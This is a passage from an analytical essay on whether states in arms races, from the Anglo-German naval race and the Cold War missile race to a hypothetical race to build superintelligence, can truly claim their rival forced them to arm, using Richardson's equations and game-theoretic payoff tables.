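On the naval question, Tirpitz later blamed the British. He claimed that they delayed the talks, moved no closer to an agreement even when Germany accepted their individual demands, and waited until 1913 to approve the central idea of reducing both fleets by a fixed ratio. He was defending his own record, but some British officials did oppose an agreement, and one wrote in July 1912 that he was devoting all his efforts to preventing any understanding. Tirpitz added that Germany had cut its planned increase from three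 ships to two, which was a real but very small concession.

Even a government that wants to prove its good faith may struggle to do so. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, uses the naval race as an example. To show that it seeks only security, a state often has to do something that would leave it more vulnerable if its rival turned out to be an aggressor. Britain could have reassured Germany by giving up its naval superiority, but if it had misjudged Germany's intentions, Grey's fear might have come true. A state's refusal to take such a risk is therefore poor evidence that it is greedy. Whether it would stop if its rival did is a separate question, and the answer may differ between races.

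### When the tests disagree

Germany looks worse than Britain in most of these comparisons. It planned a fleet that would threaten the British mainland, hoped to use its power to gain territory, and could have stopped building with less danger to its survival than Britain could, so the evidence that it was trying to coerce Britain is fairly strong. But Britain could already threaten Germany's trade before the race began, and Lee's speech would have sounded like a threat to almost anyone in Berlin. Britain may well have had the better excuse for building ships and still have used its navy to put pressure on Germany.

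The tests can conflict much more sharply. Suppose B, a small state with strong neighbors, arms first because it could not survive a surprise attack. A, a large island state, then builds a fleet to take B's colonies. B moved first, but A is seeking gain and could stop at less risk. It would be strange to call B the coercer just because it armed first.

If B wants A's colonies, the result is less clear. B moved first and wants to gain, but it may still be unable to stop safely. A can accuse B of trying to coerce it. B has a partial excuse for keeping enough weapons to defend itself, but none for the additional weapons it would need to take the colonies.

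Separating accusations from excuses makes these disagreements easier to understand. An accusation depends mostly on what a state wants and whether it makes threats to get it, while an excuse depends mostly on whether the state could safely have stopped. The order of events helps to show how much each side contributed to the danger, and a refused offer may be evidence of either a state's aims or its fears. Passing one of these tests is usually not enough for a government to prove that its rival is the coercer.

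### Narveson and the worst case

Governments are also likely to choose the test that makes their rival look worst. Narveson thought Western leaders had been doing something similar by relying on "worst-case reasoning", which means assuming the worst an enemy could do and preparing for it. He considered this reasonable against people who had already tried to kill us or made their intentions clear, but not obviously so against a rival with whom we merely differ in ideology or interest.

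Narveson imagined treating his good friend Bill this way because Bill might conceivably turn into a homicidal maniac. If Narveson stiffened whenever Bill appeared, edged toward the exit and hid the cutlery, Bill would have reason to become suspicious and afraid. A country that points large numbers of nuclear missiles at another gives it far better reason to be afraid, and the other country's response may then seem to confirm the first country's fear.

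Narveson agreed that missing a real threat could be catastrophic, which is the usual defense of worst-case reasoning. But he pointed out that wrongly assuming a threat could also be catastrophic, because it prolongs the race and increases the risk of an accident. This is why he wanted Western readers to ask whether they were the "bad guys" themselves. He thought governments had a duty to judge others' intentions carefully before calling them aggressive, and to give others no good reason to consider them aggressive.

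To satisfy the second part of that duty, Narveson proposed that a state interested only in defense should keep a clearly smaller offensive force than its rival. If the rival also wanted only defense, it would then be responsible for reducing its larger force. He thought a smaller force would not make a nuclear-armed state less safe, because it can threaten devastating retaliation with fewer weapons than its rival. He admitted that hawkish thinkers would dispute this.

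Britain could not have followed this advice in 1912. A smaller fleet would have exposed it to the invasion that Grey feared, and the 1900 memo shows that German officials were counting on that fear. So a state can be right to keep a larger force than its rival, even though the force looks threatening. But Narveson's duty to reconsider one's assumptions does not depend on his proposal about numbers, and also applies to states that need a large force. In a passage quoted by the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a collection of study notes on strategy, Jervis similarly advised people debating policy to ask what an adversary could do that would count against their own view of it. British ministers could have asked this about Germany, and also what Germans were likely to conclude from Lee's speech.

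## How far each side in the Cold War was reacting to the other

American officials following Jervis's advice during the Cold War would have had to ask which Soviet missiles were a response to American ones and which the Soviet Union would have built anyway. Soviet officials could have asked the same about American missiles. The answers would help show how far each state had helped to create the danger it complained of.

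The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson stated this problem mathematically before either country had missiles. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) describes how Richardson, a Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War.

### Richardson's equations

Suppose A has x units of arms and B has y. Richardson described how fast each amount changes over time, t:

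dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the rate at which A adds arms, and dy/dt is the rate at which B does. The coefficient k measures how strongly A reacts to B's arms, and l measures how strongly B reacts to A's. The coefficients a and b measure how much the burden of existing arms slows each state's further building, an effect Richardson called fatigue. The constants g and h are the rates at which A and B would start building if neither had any arms. Richardson called them grievances, but they can also stand for ambition or pressure from a state's own arms industry, so "drive" is a more neutral word.

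The buildup stops when both rates are zero, which means that ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. The equation for B gives y = (lx + h)/b. Putting this into the equation for A and collecting the terms in x gives A's equilibrium level, and the same steps give B's:

x* = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y* = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

The two sides settle at these levels only if ab is greater than kl. To see why, suppose A adds one unit. B eventually adds l/b units in response, and A adds k/a units for each of those, so A's first unit leads it to add another kl/ab units. Each round is smaller than the last if kl/ab is less than one, so the race dies down, but each round is bigger if kl/ab is more than one.

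Let a = b = 1 and k = l = 0.5, so that ab − kl = 0.75. If both drives are 3, A and B each settle at (3 + 1.5)/0.75 = 6. Three of A's six units come directly from its own drive, and the other three come from the pressure of B's arms.

B is only partly to blame for those three units, because it holds some of its arms in response to A. A's drive of 3 leads B to add 1.5 units, which lead A to add another 0.75, and so on. Altogether, A's own drive accounts for four of its six units and B's drive for two. A third of the pressure on A therefore comes from A's own drive, by way of B's response, and the same is true of the pressure on B.

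Suppose instead that A's drive is 6 and B's is 0. A then settles at 8 units and B at 4. A can truthfully say that it would have only 6 if B had none, but B would have built nothing if A had not. Both sides are reacting to each other, yet A created all the pressure it is under, and self-made pressure of this kind weakens a racer's plea to bystanders.

B's reaction still affects how much pressure returns to A. If B reacted half as strongly (l = 0.25), A would settle at about 6.9 units and B at about 1.7. Whether B could safely have reacted so mildly depends on what A might do to it, which the equations leave out.

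B may also not react to A at all. If l = 0 and the drives are 3 for A and 6 for B, both sides settle at 6, as they did when each had a drive of 3, but now none of the pressure on A results from its own arming.

| | A's arms | B's arms | Pressure on A from B's arms | Part of it due to A's own drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both react, and each has a drive of 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Both react, but only A has a drive | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
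| Only A reacts, and B has the larger drive | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The fact that each side has six units doesn't show how much of the pressure on A came from A itself. That depends on what B would do if A cut its arms.

In all these examples, the two sides end up at the same levels wherever they start, so it makes no lasting difference who moved first. If kl is greater than ab, the race is unstable and the starting point matters a great deal, but it hardly matters who disturbed it. For example, if a = b = 1, k = l = 2 and both drives are −3, which Richardson's model allows for states that are content with each other, the two sides can balance at three units each. If either side then adds just 0.2 units, both will have about 18 after five years, with the rates measured per year. If either side cuts 0.2 units instead, both will disarm completely in about three and a half years.

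In a race like this, knowing which side added the 0.2 units explains very little. How strongly the two sides react to each other explains much more, and either side could stabilize the race on its own by reacting less than a quarter as strongly. If both drives are positive, the race grows even without a disturbance.

Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, criticizes them because the states in them react automatically and never choose anything. This seriously limits their use in judging claims of coercion. A state that says it was forced means that its alternatives were unacceptable, but k, the strength of its reaction to the other side's arms, would be the same whether it had no safe alternative or had panicked.

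In Fearon's own model, two states repeatedly choose whether to build another unit of arms and then whether to attack. Suppose an attacker needs one and a half times as many arms as the defender to win. If conquest is valuable enough and building is cheap enough, two identical states will each build three units and stop. At two units each, either could win by secretly building a third, but at three each, a fourth would not be enough. Both states build in the same rounds, each under pressure from what the other could do, so a researcher who looked only for one side's buildup following the other's would miss that pressure.

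Fearon also considers a state that wants only security and a rival that values conquest. On average, the more peaceful state builds more weapons because it needs them to deter its rival, while the rival has little reason to pay for an army it will not be able to use.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), a supposed lead that politicians and journalists called the missile gap. An intelligence estimate of February 1960, which appears in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, predicted 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 and 350 to 450 by mid-1963. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, predicting 640 by mid-1963. He thought Soviet leaders wanted superiority so decisive that they could impose their will on the United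 States or destroy it as a world power.

In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows that the Air Force dissented again and put the number at about 50. In the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), the agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of ICBM at only one site, with four launchers. It may have been able to fire a few more from its test range.

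U.S. intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union had found its first ICBM too cumbersome and had decided to wait for a better one. But the Soviet government had also encouraged Americans to overestimate its ICBM force. Its propaganda suggested great strength in ICBMs when most of its long-range missiles could reach only Europe and other nearby regions, so Soviet leaders could not fairly blame Americans for believing it. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) held that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and put more weight on Soviet progress with missiles and space flight from the summer of 1957.

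Americans also disagreed among themselves. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency had made separate estimates of the missile balance. The Air Force would operate most of the new American missiles, so it had an interest in a high estimate, although it may still have believed its figures. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof came only with a satellite mission in late 1961. Until then, frightened officials could point out that much of Siberia had not been observed.

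The missile gap shows that a state can sincerely react to a threat that barely exists. In Richardson's terms, the United States was responding to a forecast of y, the Soviet level of arms. Its fear was a fairly good excuse for new missiles in 1960, when its leaders had some reason to believe the forecast, but a weaker one by 1962.

In December 1962, more than a year after the estimate had collapsed, McNamara advised President Kennedy to take the requirement for strategic forces "and double it and buy it". *Action, Reaction* (2014), an Arms Control Wonk article by Michael Krepon, quotes the conversation. McNamara said that the estimates were uncertain and that he did not want to risk having too few weapons. He had some reason for caution, since the agencies still thought Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. But he said himself that he was asking for twice what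 any reasonable person would call necessary. Soviet planners had to respond to all the weapons the United States built, including those it had bought as a precaution.

### McNamara and Wohlstetter

By September 1967 McNamara was describing the race very differently. He told newspaper editors and publishers that, whatever the two sides intended, a buildup by one would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". He said this action-reaction phenomenon fueled the arms race. On this view, the Soviet buildup of the 1960s was at least partly a response to the American one, and American restraint might have produced Soviet restraint.

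The same speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, also contained a reason to doubt this. McNamara (1967) said that the United States had to plan for "a worst plausible case". He did not believe that the Soviet Union was seriously trying to acquire the ability to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike. But he considered the question in a sense irrelevant, because the United States would keep its ability to retaliate whatever the Soviet Union intended or did. A state that plans this way will not respond much to a rival's restraint, at least until the restraint has lasted long enough to change what the state considers plausible.

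McNamara said 400 weapons of about a megaton each would be enough to destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. Some of this surplus was a reasonable precaution, since a surprise attack could destroy many weapons before the United States could use them. But most of the 656 missile launchers on submarines were hidden at sea at any time, so the precaution does not obviously explain the whole surplus.

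McNamara himself gave another explanation, a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons. He said that when a system works, pressure comes from many directions to buy far more of it than is prudent. That pressure is mostly domestic. In the same speech he endorsed a limited missile defense, supposedly against China, although he feared that the Soviet Union would answer a large American defense with more missiles. Krepon calls the speech deeply conflicted, which seems fair.

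The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the action-reaction theory in the journal *Foreign Policy* in 1974, calling it a "portentous tautology", as Arms Control Wonk reports. If any Soviet program counts as a reaction to some earlier American program, however different or distant, then no evidence could show that the Soviet Union was not reacting. To be informative, the theory has to predict which weapons will follow which, in what numbers, and how soon.

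Wohlstetter also disputed the belief that American officials constantly exaggerated the Soviet threat and built too much as a result. He argued that after the missile gap, they had usually forecast too few Soviet missiles, and that American spending on strategic forces had fallen. The forecasts in the declassified estimates support him on the later 1960s, but they also show that the agencies had earlier made forecasts that were much too high.

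| Date of the forecast | Predicted Soviet ICBM launchers | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 in mid-1961 | 10–25 in September 1961 |
| February 1960 | 350–450 in mid-1963 | 105–120 in October 1963 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 in mid-1963 | 105–120 in October 1963 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 in mid-1969 | 1,254 in 1970 |

The 1963 figures leave out the test range. The 1970 figure leaves out some older missiles and comes from Soviet records published in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008). McNamara noticed the change as it was happening. In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he said he expected 600 to 700 Soviet launchers by fiscal year 1968, above the official estimate of 514 to 582.

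These errors make it hard to attribute the whole American buildup to exaggerated fear, but they do not show that the Soviet Union was building for reasons of its own. In 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in underground silos. Soviet leaders may have built more than American analysts expected because those missiles alarmed them more than the analysts realized.

*The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) takes Wohlstetter's argument further and reports finding no empirical evidence that rivals respond to American restraint with restraint of their own. It cites Richard Foster, an analyst who estimated in 1969 that Soviet spending on strategic forces was $16 billion to $18 billion a year and rising, while American spending had fallen to $8 billion or $9 billion. It also quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary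 of defense: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

Richardson's equations predict the behavior Brown described when a rival is catching up, so Brown's remark does not refute them. In the example in which only A has a drive, if A has eight units and B has two, B adds arms at a rate of 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2 units a year. If A now cuts its arms to seven units, B still adds 1.5 a year, even though it is only reacting to A. To show that the Soviet Union was not reacting, one would need to show that its building did not slow down, or that it continued well past the point where Soviet leaders could feel safe.

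Trachtenberg and his coauthors advocate American nuclear modernization, and many of the former officials they interviewed had helped run the policies in question. They do not deny that the two sides influenced each other, but they think the United States was mostly trying to preserve its deterrent in the face of a massive Soviet buildup. This resembles the last row of the table of Richardson's cases, in which A reacts to B but B has its own reasons to build.

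They support their case with a 1981 Pentagon history, which found that neither country had built its forces only in direct and immediate reaction to the other. But the historians also described "complex patterns of mutual influence", and rejected sweeping generalizations about "inexorable Soviet designs" as firmly as those about action and reaction. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with either McNamara's view or the claim that the Soviet Union alone drove the race.

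### Testing for reactions

If the dispute were only about the sizes of k and l, statisticians might settle it. Richardson himself tested his equations against the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the equations predict for an unstable race, and he took this as support for them.

Smith explains why it was weak support. Spending can also grow exponentially without either country reacting to the other, because each has a military establishment that demands more every year. Both countries may also be responding to a third. A third country can even make a race unstable when no two of the countries would race on their own. Suppose that each country has a fatigue coefficient of 1 and adds 0.6 units for every unit that any rival has. Two such countries would settle down, since 0.6 × 0.6 is less than 1. But with three, each country reacts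 to two rivals, so when all of them add a unit, each adds another 1.2 in response, and the race grows. Every government could then truthfully say that it would have been at peace with either of the others alone.

Later researchers tested more directly whether one country's arms in a given year depended on the other's arms in earlier years. Most surveys of this work have found little evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan were a partial exception. Their military spending from 1962 to 1997 looked more like a steady reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

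The results are weak partly because a country's spending last year predicts its spending this year so well that little variation is left for its rival's spending to explain. This may mean that countries set their budgets largely independently of their rivals, as critics of Richardson suspected. It may also mean that governments respond slowly and build a rival's threat into plans that last for years. The coefficient a does not help decide between these explanations, because it can represent fatigue, slow adjustment toward a target, or bureaucratic inertia, and the equation is the same in each case.

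Researchers also have to choose what to count. Spending is a poor measure of the military strength it produces, and comparisons of Soviet and American spending depend heavily on the exchange rate used. A state may also answer one kind of weapon with another. If A builds missile defenses and B responds by putting several warheads on each missile, a researcher who counts only missiles will miss the reaction. Researchers must also decide which time lags and other causes to include. A test may therefore fail only because the researcher chose badly, and a researcher who wants a particular result can keep changing the choices until it appears.

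In 1960 and 1961 American leaders were reacting to a supposed missile gap, but the Soviet missiles they feared did not exist. Comparing American building with the true Soviet numbers would therefore understate how much fear of the Soviet Union affected them. A weak correlation between two rivals' building does not prove that they ignored each other, and a strong one would not prove that either coerced the other, since shops also respond to each other's price cuts without coercion.

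### What Soviet records added

After the Cold War, researchers could study the reasons for Soviet decisions directly instead of inferring them from the number of missiles. Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defense industry. The papers cover the Soviet modernization of ICBMs in the 1970s, the program that alarmed Americans most.

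Soviet military, industrial and political leaders argued so bitterly about nuclear strategy in the late 1960s and early 1970s that the dispute became known as the "small civil war". They could keep their vulnerable missiles from the 1960s, which would be useful mainly if the Soviet Union fired first, or pay for missiles that could survive an attack. They decided to put missiles with several separately targeted warheads, known as MIRVs, in stronger silos, so that enough warheads would survive to retaliate. The United States was already deploying such missiles, and the Soviet Union deployed its first in 1974.

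The Soviet missile force looked to Americans like preparation for a first strike. By the end of the 1970s the Soviet Union had almost 500 missiles with MIRVs, carrying more than 3,000 warheads. American analysts thought that warheads from the improved versions would usually land within 220 to 280 meters of their targets, close enough to destroy many American silos. In 1978 they projected that an attack in 1988 with two warheads per silo would leave no more than about 17 of the 1,000 American silo-based missiles. Many American experts and politicians warned of a "window of vulnerability", during which the Soviet Union might threaten the United States and get its way.

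In Soviet tests, the missiles typically missed by 350 to 400 meters, more than American intelligence had estimated. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force was barely as capable of destroying American silos in 1991 as American intelligence had believed it to be a decade earlier. Analysts had also thought Soviet silos were several times as strong as they really were. Podvig found nothing in the documents to suggest that the Soviet Union aimed to strike the United States first, and a good deal of evidence that its planners wanted to be able to retaliate. For example, they spent heavily on mobile missiles and radiation-resistant electronics, but never deployed the guided warheads that would have made their missiles much more accurate.

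These findings weaken the American accusation that Soviet leaders were preparing to win a nuclear war. They weaken the American excuse less, because the Soviet Union kept its test results secret, and a government may reasonably fear a weapon that it cannot inspect. Another weakness of the excuse is that American leaders could have known at the time that the supposed window would not leave the country helpless. Even by US estimates from the period, American submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy by value if the ICBMs were lost.

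Podvig thinks the Soviet buildup was driven "primarily by the inertia of the military industrial complex" and by the lack of any means to restrain it, not simply by a reaction to the United States. Soviet leaders chose three different missiles with MIRVs largely to satisfy the rival organizations that designed them and to save money on converting silos. They planned to have 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and then hold that level, whereas American analysts predicted about 10,000 by 1988.

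### Pressure from within

Former Soviet officials gave a similar account in interviews for a Pentagon contractor's 1995 study, which Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published and summarized in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Defense manufacturers supplied more weapons than the armed forces asked for, including some they did not want. Design bureaus competed in what amounted to an internal arms race, producing several ICBMs for the same purpose. Industry officials objected to proposals to build fewer missiles, saying this would cause unemployment. After Dmitri Ustinov, who had run the defense industries, became defense minister, one general said that the armed forces had been "taken over by the enemy".

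Officers had an obvious reason to blame manufacturers for an arms race that had ruined the country, and they were recalling events from many years earlier. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had commissioned the study, was not persuaded that industry had determined the size of the Soviet force. But Podvig's documents, which date from the time of the decisions, support the officers' account.

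The interviews also show that Soviet fear was real. Nearly all the officials said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. They had seen in satellite photographs that American silos were close together and not very well protected, and inferred that the missiles inside were meant to be fired first. American analysts were drawing a similar conclusion about Soviet missiles from their size and accuracy. A general who was at a 1972 exercise said that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and wanted to be sure it really was an exercise.

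The Soviet fear had some basis. American war plans included an option to strike first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming, and Soviet commanders had wanted a similar option. Mutual fear, as in the spiral model, therefore contributed to the arms race, along with industrial interests that would have pressed for more missiles even if tensions had been lower.

The contractor's study found that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of missiles it built depended more on the need to keep factories running. If so, the United States had a good deal of influence on what kind of missiles the Soviet Union developed and much less on how many it built. The Soviet Union could then more believably claim that the Americans had forced it to protect its silos than that they had forced it to produce three new missiles at once.

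The United States also faced internal pressure. McNamara struggled to reduce the number of nuclear weapons the armed services said they needed. In WGBH's *Nuclear vs. Conventional Deterrent in Europe*, an American speaker recalls that planners in the 1950s picked a very high figure for nuclear weapons in Europe "out of the air". The United States later cut the number to 7,000, then to 6,000 in 1979 and 4,800 a few years later, and the speaker saw no military rationale for any of these totals. A Soviet commander would have had to take all of those weapons seriously, regardless of why they were there.

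A state that builds missiles to protect jobs endangers its rival as much as if it built them out of hatred. It has little reason to complain if the rival responds, since in Richardson's terms the resulting pressure comes from the state's own drive.

Nobody can divide the pressure of the Cold War into exact shares, as one can in Richardson's examples, because nobody has reliable values for the superpowers' reactions and drives. These values probably also changed over time. The United States reacted strongly to Soviet missiles in 1960, when most of the missiles it feared did not exist, and apparently less strongly in the later 1960s, when the Soviet Union was building them quickly.

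The records still show that the Soviet Union had a substantial drive of its own to arm, and that its leaders were also responding to American weapons and plans. The United States therefore did not create all the pressure it was under, but neither was it merely defending itself against a rival that would have behaved the same way whatever it did. Missile counts cannot show what either country hoped to gain by threats. Trachtenberg and colleagues point out that Soviet leaders connected their nuclear strength with a more assertive foreign policy in the 1970s. That is better evidence for accusing them of coercion than the number of warheads, though it concerns what they wanted from their weapons and not whether they forced the United States to build more.

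### The bomb after the German threat

The Manhattan Project, the American-led program that built the first atomic bombs, is an earlier case in which the rival dropped out of the race. Many of the scientists who pressed for it, including refugees from Europe, feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944, an Allied mission studied German scientific papers found in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested a bomb in July and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

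In Richardson's terms, the German threat had fallen to almost nothing, yet the American effort continued to grow. The fear of Germany may still have been sincere, since the scientists could not have known in 1942 how little progress Germany would make. In 1945 the United States was still at war with Japan, the project had enormous factories and thousands of employees, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. Any of these might explain why the work continued after the fear of Germany, which had made it seem necessary to begin, no longer applied.

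Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944, had persuaded himself to work on the bomb because he believed that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. He later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say at a dinner that March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. When Rotblat learned toward the end of the year that Germany had given up its attempt to build a bomb, he asked to leave, and he did so in December.

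Rotblat's account is the main evidence for what Groves said, but he published it some forty years afterwards, so it is weak evidence of American policy. His explanation of why other scientists stayed is more useful. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. A scientist leaving the project also posed far less risk to the country than a government stopping it in wartime. The war with Japan may have justified continuing, but after the end of 1944 nobody who knew what the mission had found could still say that the threat of a German bomb forced them to continue.

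## Whether each side would stop if the other did

The United States went on building its atomic bomb after Germany had stopped trying to build one. Rivals rarely stop, so anyone judging a participant's claim that it was forced to race usually has to work out what it would have done if its rival had stopped. Game theorists approach such questions by listing what each side would gain or lose from every combination of choices. They often describe an arms race as either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

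### Fear and greed

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, whatever the other does, though both prefer that neither builds. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's online post from August 2026, gives the example of two states that could build nuclear weapons. Building costs 1. If only one state builds, it can take 2 from its rival, so it ends up 1 ahead and the rival loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything, and each loses the 1 it spent.

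The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, which Jervis retells. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag. If one runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but will chase a rabbit if he expects another hunter to do so. Between states, a stag hunt is a game in which each side prefers not to build weapons if the other doesn't, but prefers to build them if the other does.

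The post illustrates the stag hunt with a decision to use nuclear weapons. Two states can each retaliate if attacked, but attacking first weakens the other side's retaliation. The table shows one state's payoffs in each example, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: building nuclear weapons | Stag hunt: launching a nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side does it | 0 | 0 |
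| Only this state does it | 1 | −2 |
| Only the rival does it | −2 | −5 |
| Both do it | −1 | −4 |

Greed is the wish to be the only one with the weapons, measured as what a state gets if it builds alone minus what it gets if neither side builds. Fear is the wish not to be the only one without them, measured as what a state gets if both sides build minus what it gets if only its rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma, greed is 1 − 0 = 1 and fear is −1 − (−2) = 1. In the stag hunt, fear is also 1, since −4 − (−5) = 1, but greed is −2, so a state would rather not build if its rival doesn't. Jervis also notes that a prisoner's dilemma contains offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect.

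"Greed" here describes only how a state would respond to a rival that held back. The state need not be ambitious. A frightened state may want to be the only one with a weapon because it would feel safest that way.

### What the games imply for "they made me"

A state in a prisoner's dilemma would build weapons even if its rival stopped, so the rival's weapons cannot be the whole reason for its own, though they may be part of it. The state may also have built more than it would have without a rival. In one of the Richardson examples, racer A had eight units of arms but would have had six without a rival. Such a state can truthfully say that its rival made it build as much as it did, but not that its rival made it build at all.

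A state that would rather neither side built weapons than both did can truthfully say that it would accept a limit on both. Jervis observes that each player would give up the power to defect if the others gave it up too. If the two states expect to face the same choice many times, each may also hold back for fear of losing the other's cooperation.

In a stag hunt, both sides can be entirely truthful when they claim they were forced to build weapons. Neither wants to be the only one armed, and each builds only because it expects the other to. Once each is confident that the other has stopped, neither would gain by starting again, so the halt is stable. A government that says it built only because of its rival is therefore also claiming that it would stop if it could be sure the rival had. Its excuse is weaker if it never tried to find out whether the rival had stopped, or never gave the rival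 any reason to trust it.

Some states would rather race than have neither side build, perhaps because they expect to win. Game theorists call this deadlock. Such a state would reject even a limit that bound both sides equally, and its claim that its rival forced it to build would be false.

| The state's preferences | Would it stop if its rival did? | Would it accept a limit that binds both? | Is "they made me build" true? |
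|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Yes, if it was sure of the rival | Yes | It can be wholly true |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No | Yes | At most partly |
| Deadlock | No | No | No |

People can also fail to ask what their state would do if its rival stopped, simply by leaving out an option. The British railway memorandum of 1903, for example, covered only three of the four possibilities.

| | Russia builds a railway | Russia does not |
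|---|---|---|
| Britain builds a railway | The advantages cancel and Britain has spent a good deal of money | Britain gains a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost |
| Britain does not | Britain is much worse off | Not mentioned |

The missing entry is the case where neither country built. Britain would stay as it was and save its money, which is better than if both built, so the memorandum does not describe a deadlock. But it does not show whether Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because its author, W. G. Nicholson, never asked whether a British railway would be worth its cost if Russia built none. If it would, Britain had its own reason to build and could not attribute the decision entirely to Russia. If not, Britain's only reason was fear of a Russian railway, and the obvious step was to ask whether Russia would agree that neither should build.

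Nicholson also called the advantage Britain would gain from building alone "defensive" and the one Russia would gain "offensive". A Russian officer might well have used the labels the other way around. Jervis thought that leaving out the fourth possibility strongly biased the analysis. With only three possibilities, building looks like the right response to anything Russia might do.

### A race that could end in catastrophe

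The 2026 post is mainly about the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Many who favor speed say the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so restraint is hopeless even if everyone would prefer it. The post argues that whether it is one depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of what it builds.

Let W be the value of winning the race with an AI that the winner controls. Losing to such a winner is assumed to be as bad as winning is good, so it is worth −W. Let D, a negative number, be the value of a catastrophe in which the winner loses control and everybody suffers, and let q be the chance of this. If both sides build, each is equally likely to win. If neither builds, nothing happens. One side's payoffs are then:

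- Neither builds: 0
- It builds alone: (1 − q)W + qD
- Only its rival builds: −(1 − q)W + qD
- Both build: qD

The last entry contains only the risk of catastrophe because an even chance of W and −W averages to zero.

Suppose the rival refrains. Refraining is then the better reply if 0 is greater than (1 − q)W + qD. Writing |D| for the size of the catastrophe, this means that q|D| must be greater than (1 − q)W, or

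q > W/(W + |D|).

If the rival builds, building beats refraining by (1 − q)W, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. So fear always gives each side a reason to build, but greed does so only when q is below the threshold. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it.

If winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and catastrophe is worth −9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. The payoffs on either side of it look like this:

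| | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds alone | 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 | 0.80 − 1.80 = −1.00 |
| Only the rival builds | −0.95 − 0.45 = −1.40 | −0.80 − 1.80 = −2.60 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Greed | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Fear | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Fear is almost the same in both columns, but at 20 percent neither side would want to build superintelligence if the other held back.

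The post partly answered Hunter Ash, a writer who had argued that the chance of doom would need to be "well north of 50%" before restraint made sense. Ash reasoned that nobody can retaliate against a rival who has already built a superintelligence, so a side that holds back and is deceived has lost. By the formula, the threshold is 50 percent only if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and it falls to 1 percent if catastrophe is 99 times as bad.

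The formula also leaves out the cost of losing, which is what racers usually talk about, because losing matters only if the rival builds. The prospect of living under a rival's superintelligence is a good reason to say "we must build if they do", but it is no reason to build if they don't. However terrible losing would be, a racer that says it was forced still has to explain why it would stop if its rival stopped, and that depends on how it compares winning with catastrophe.

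### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Suppose A's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, B's leaders put it at 20 percent, and each side knows what the other thinks. A will build regardless of what B does. B would refrain if A did, but it knows that A will build, and it then expects to lose 1.80 if it builds and 2.60 if it doesn't. So both build, and each can say that the other forced it, but only B's claim is true because A would have built anyway.

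An observer could not tell the two programs apart, because A and B are doing the same thing. A's leaders are not necessarily wicked, since they may sincerely believe their estimate, and it may be correct. They also don't want B to build, so on Nozick's account they are not coercing B. But they cannot say that they are building because of B.

A would nonetheless prefer that neither side built, since 0 is better than −0.45, so it should accept a limit that bound both sides even though it would not hold back on its own. If evidence showed that the danger was greater than 10 percent, A would not even want to build alone. B therefore has a good reason to share any such evidence with A, which is unusual between rivals in an arms race.

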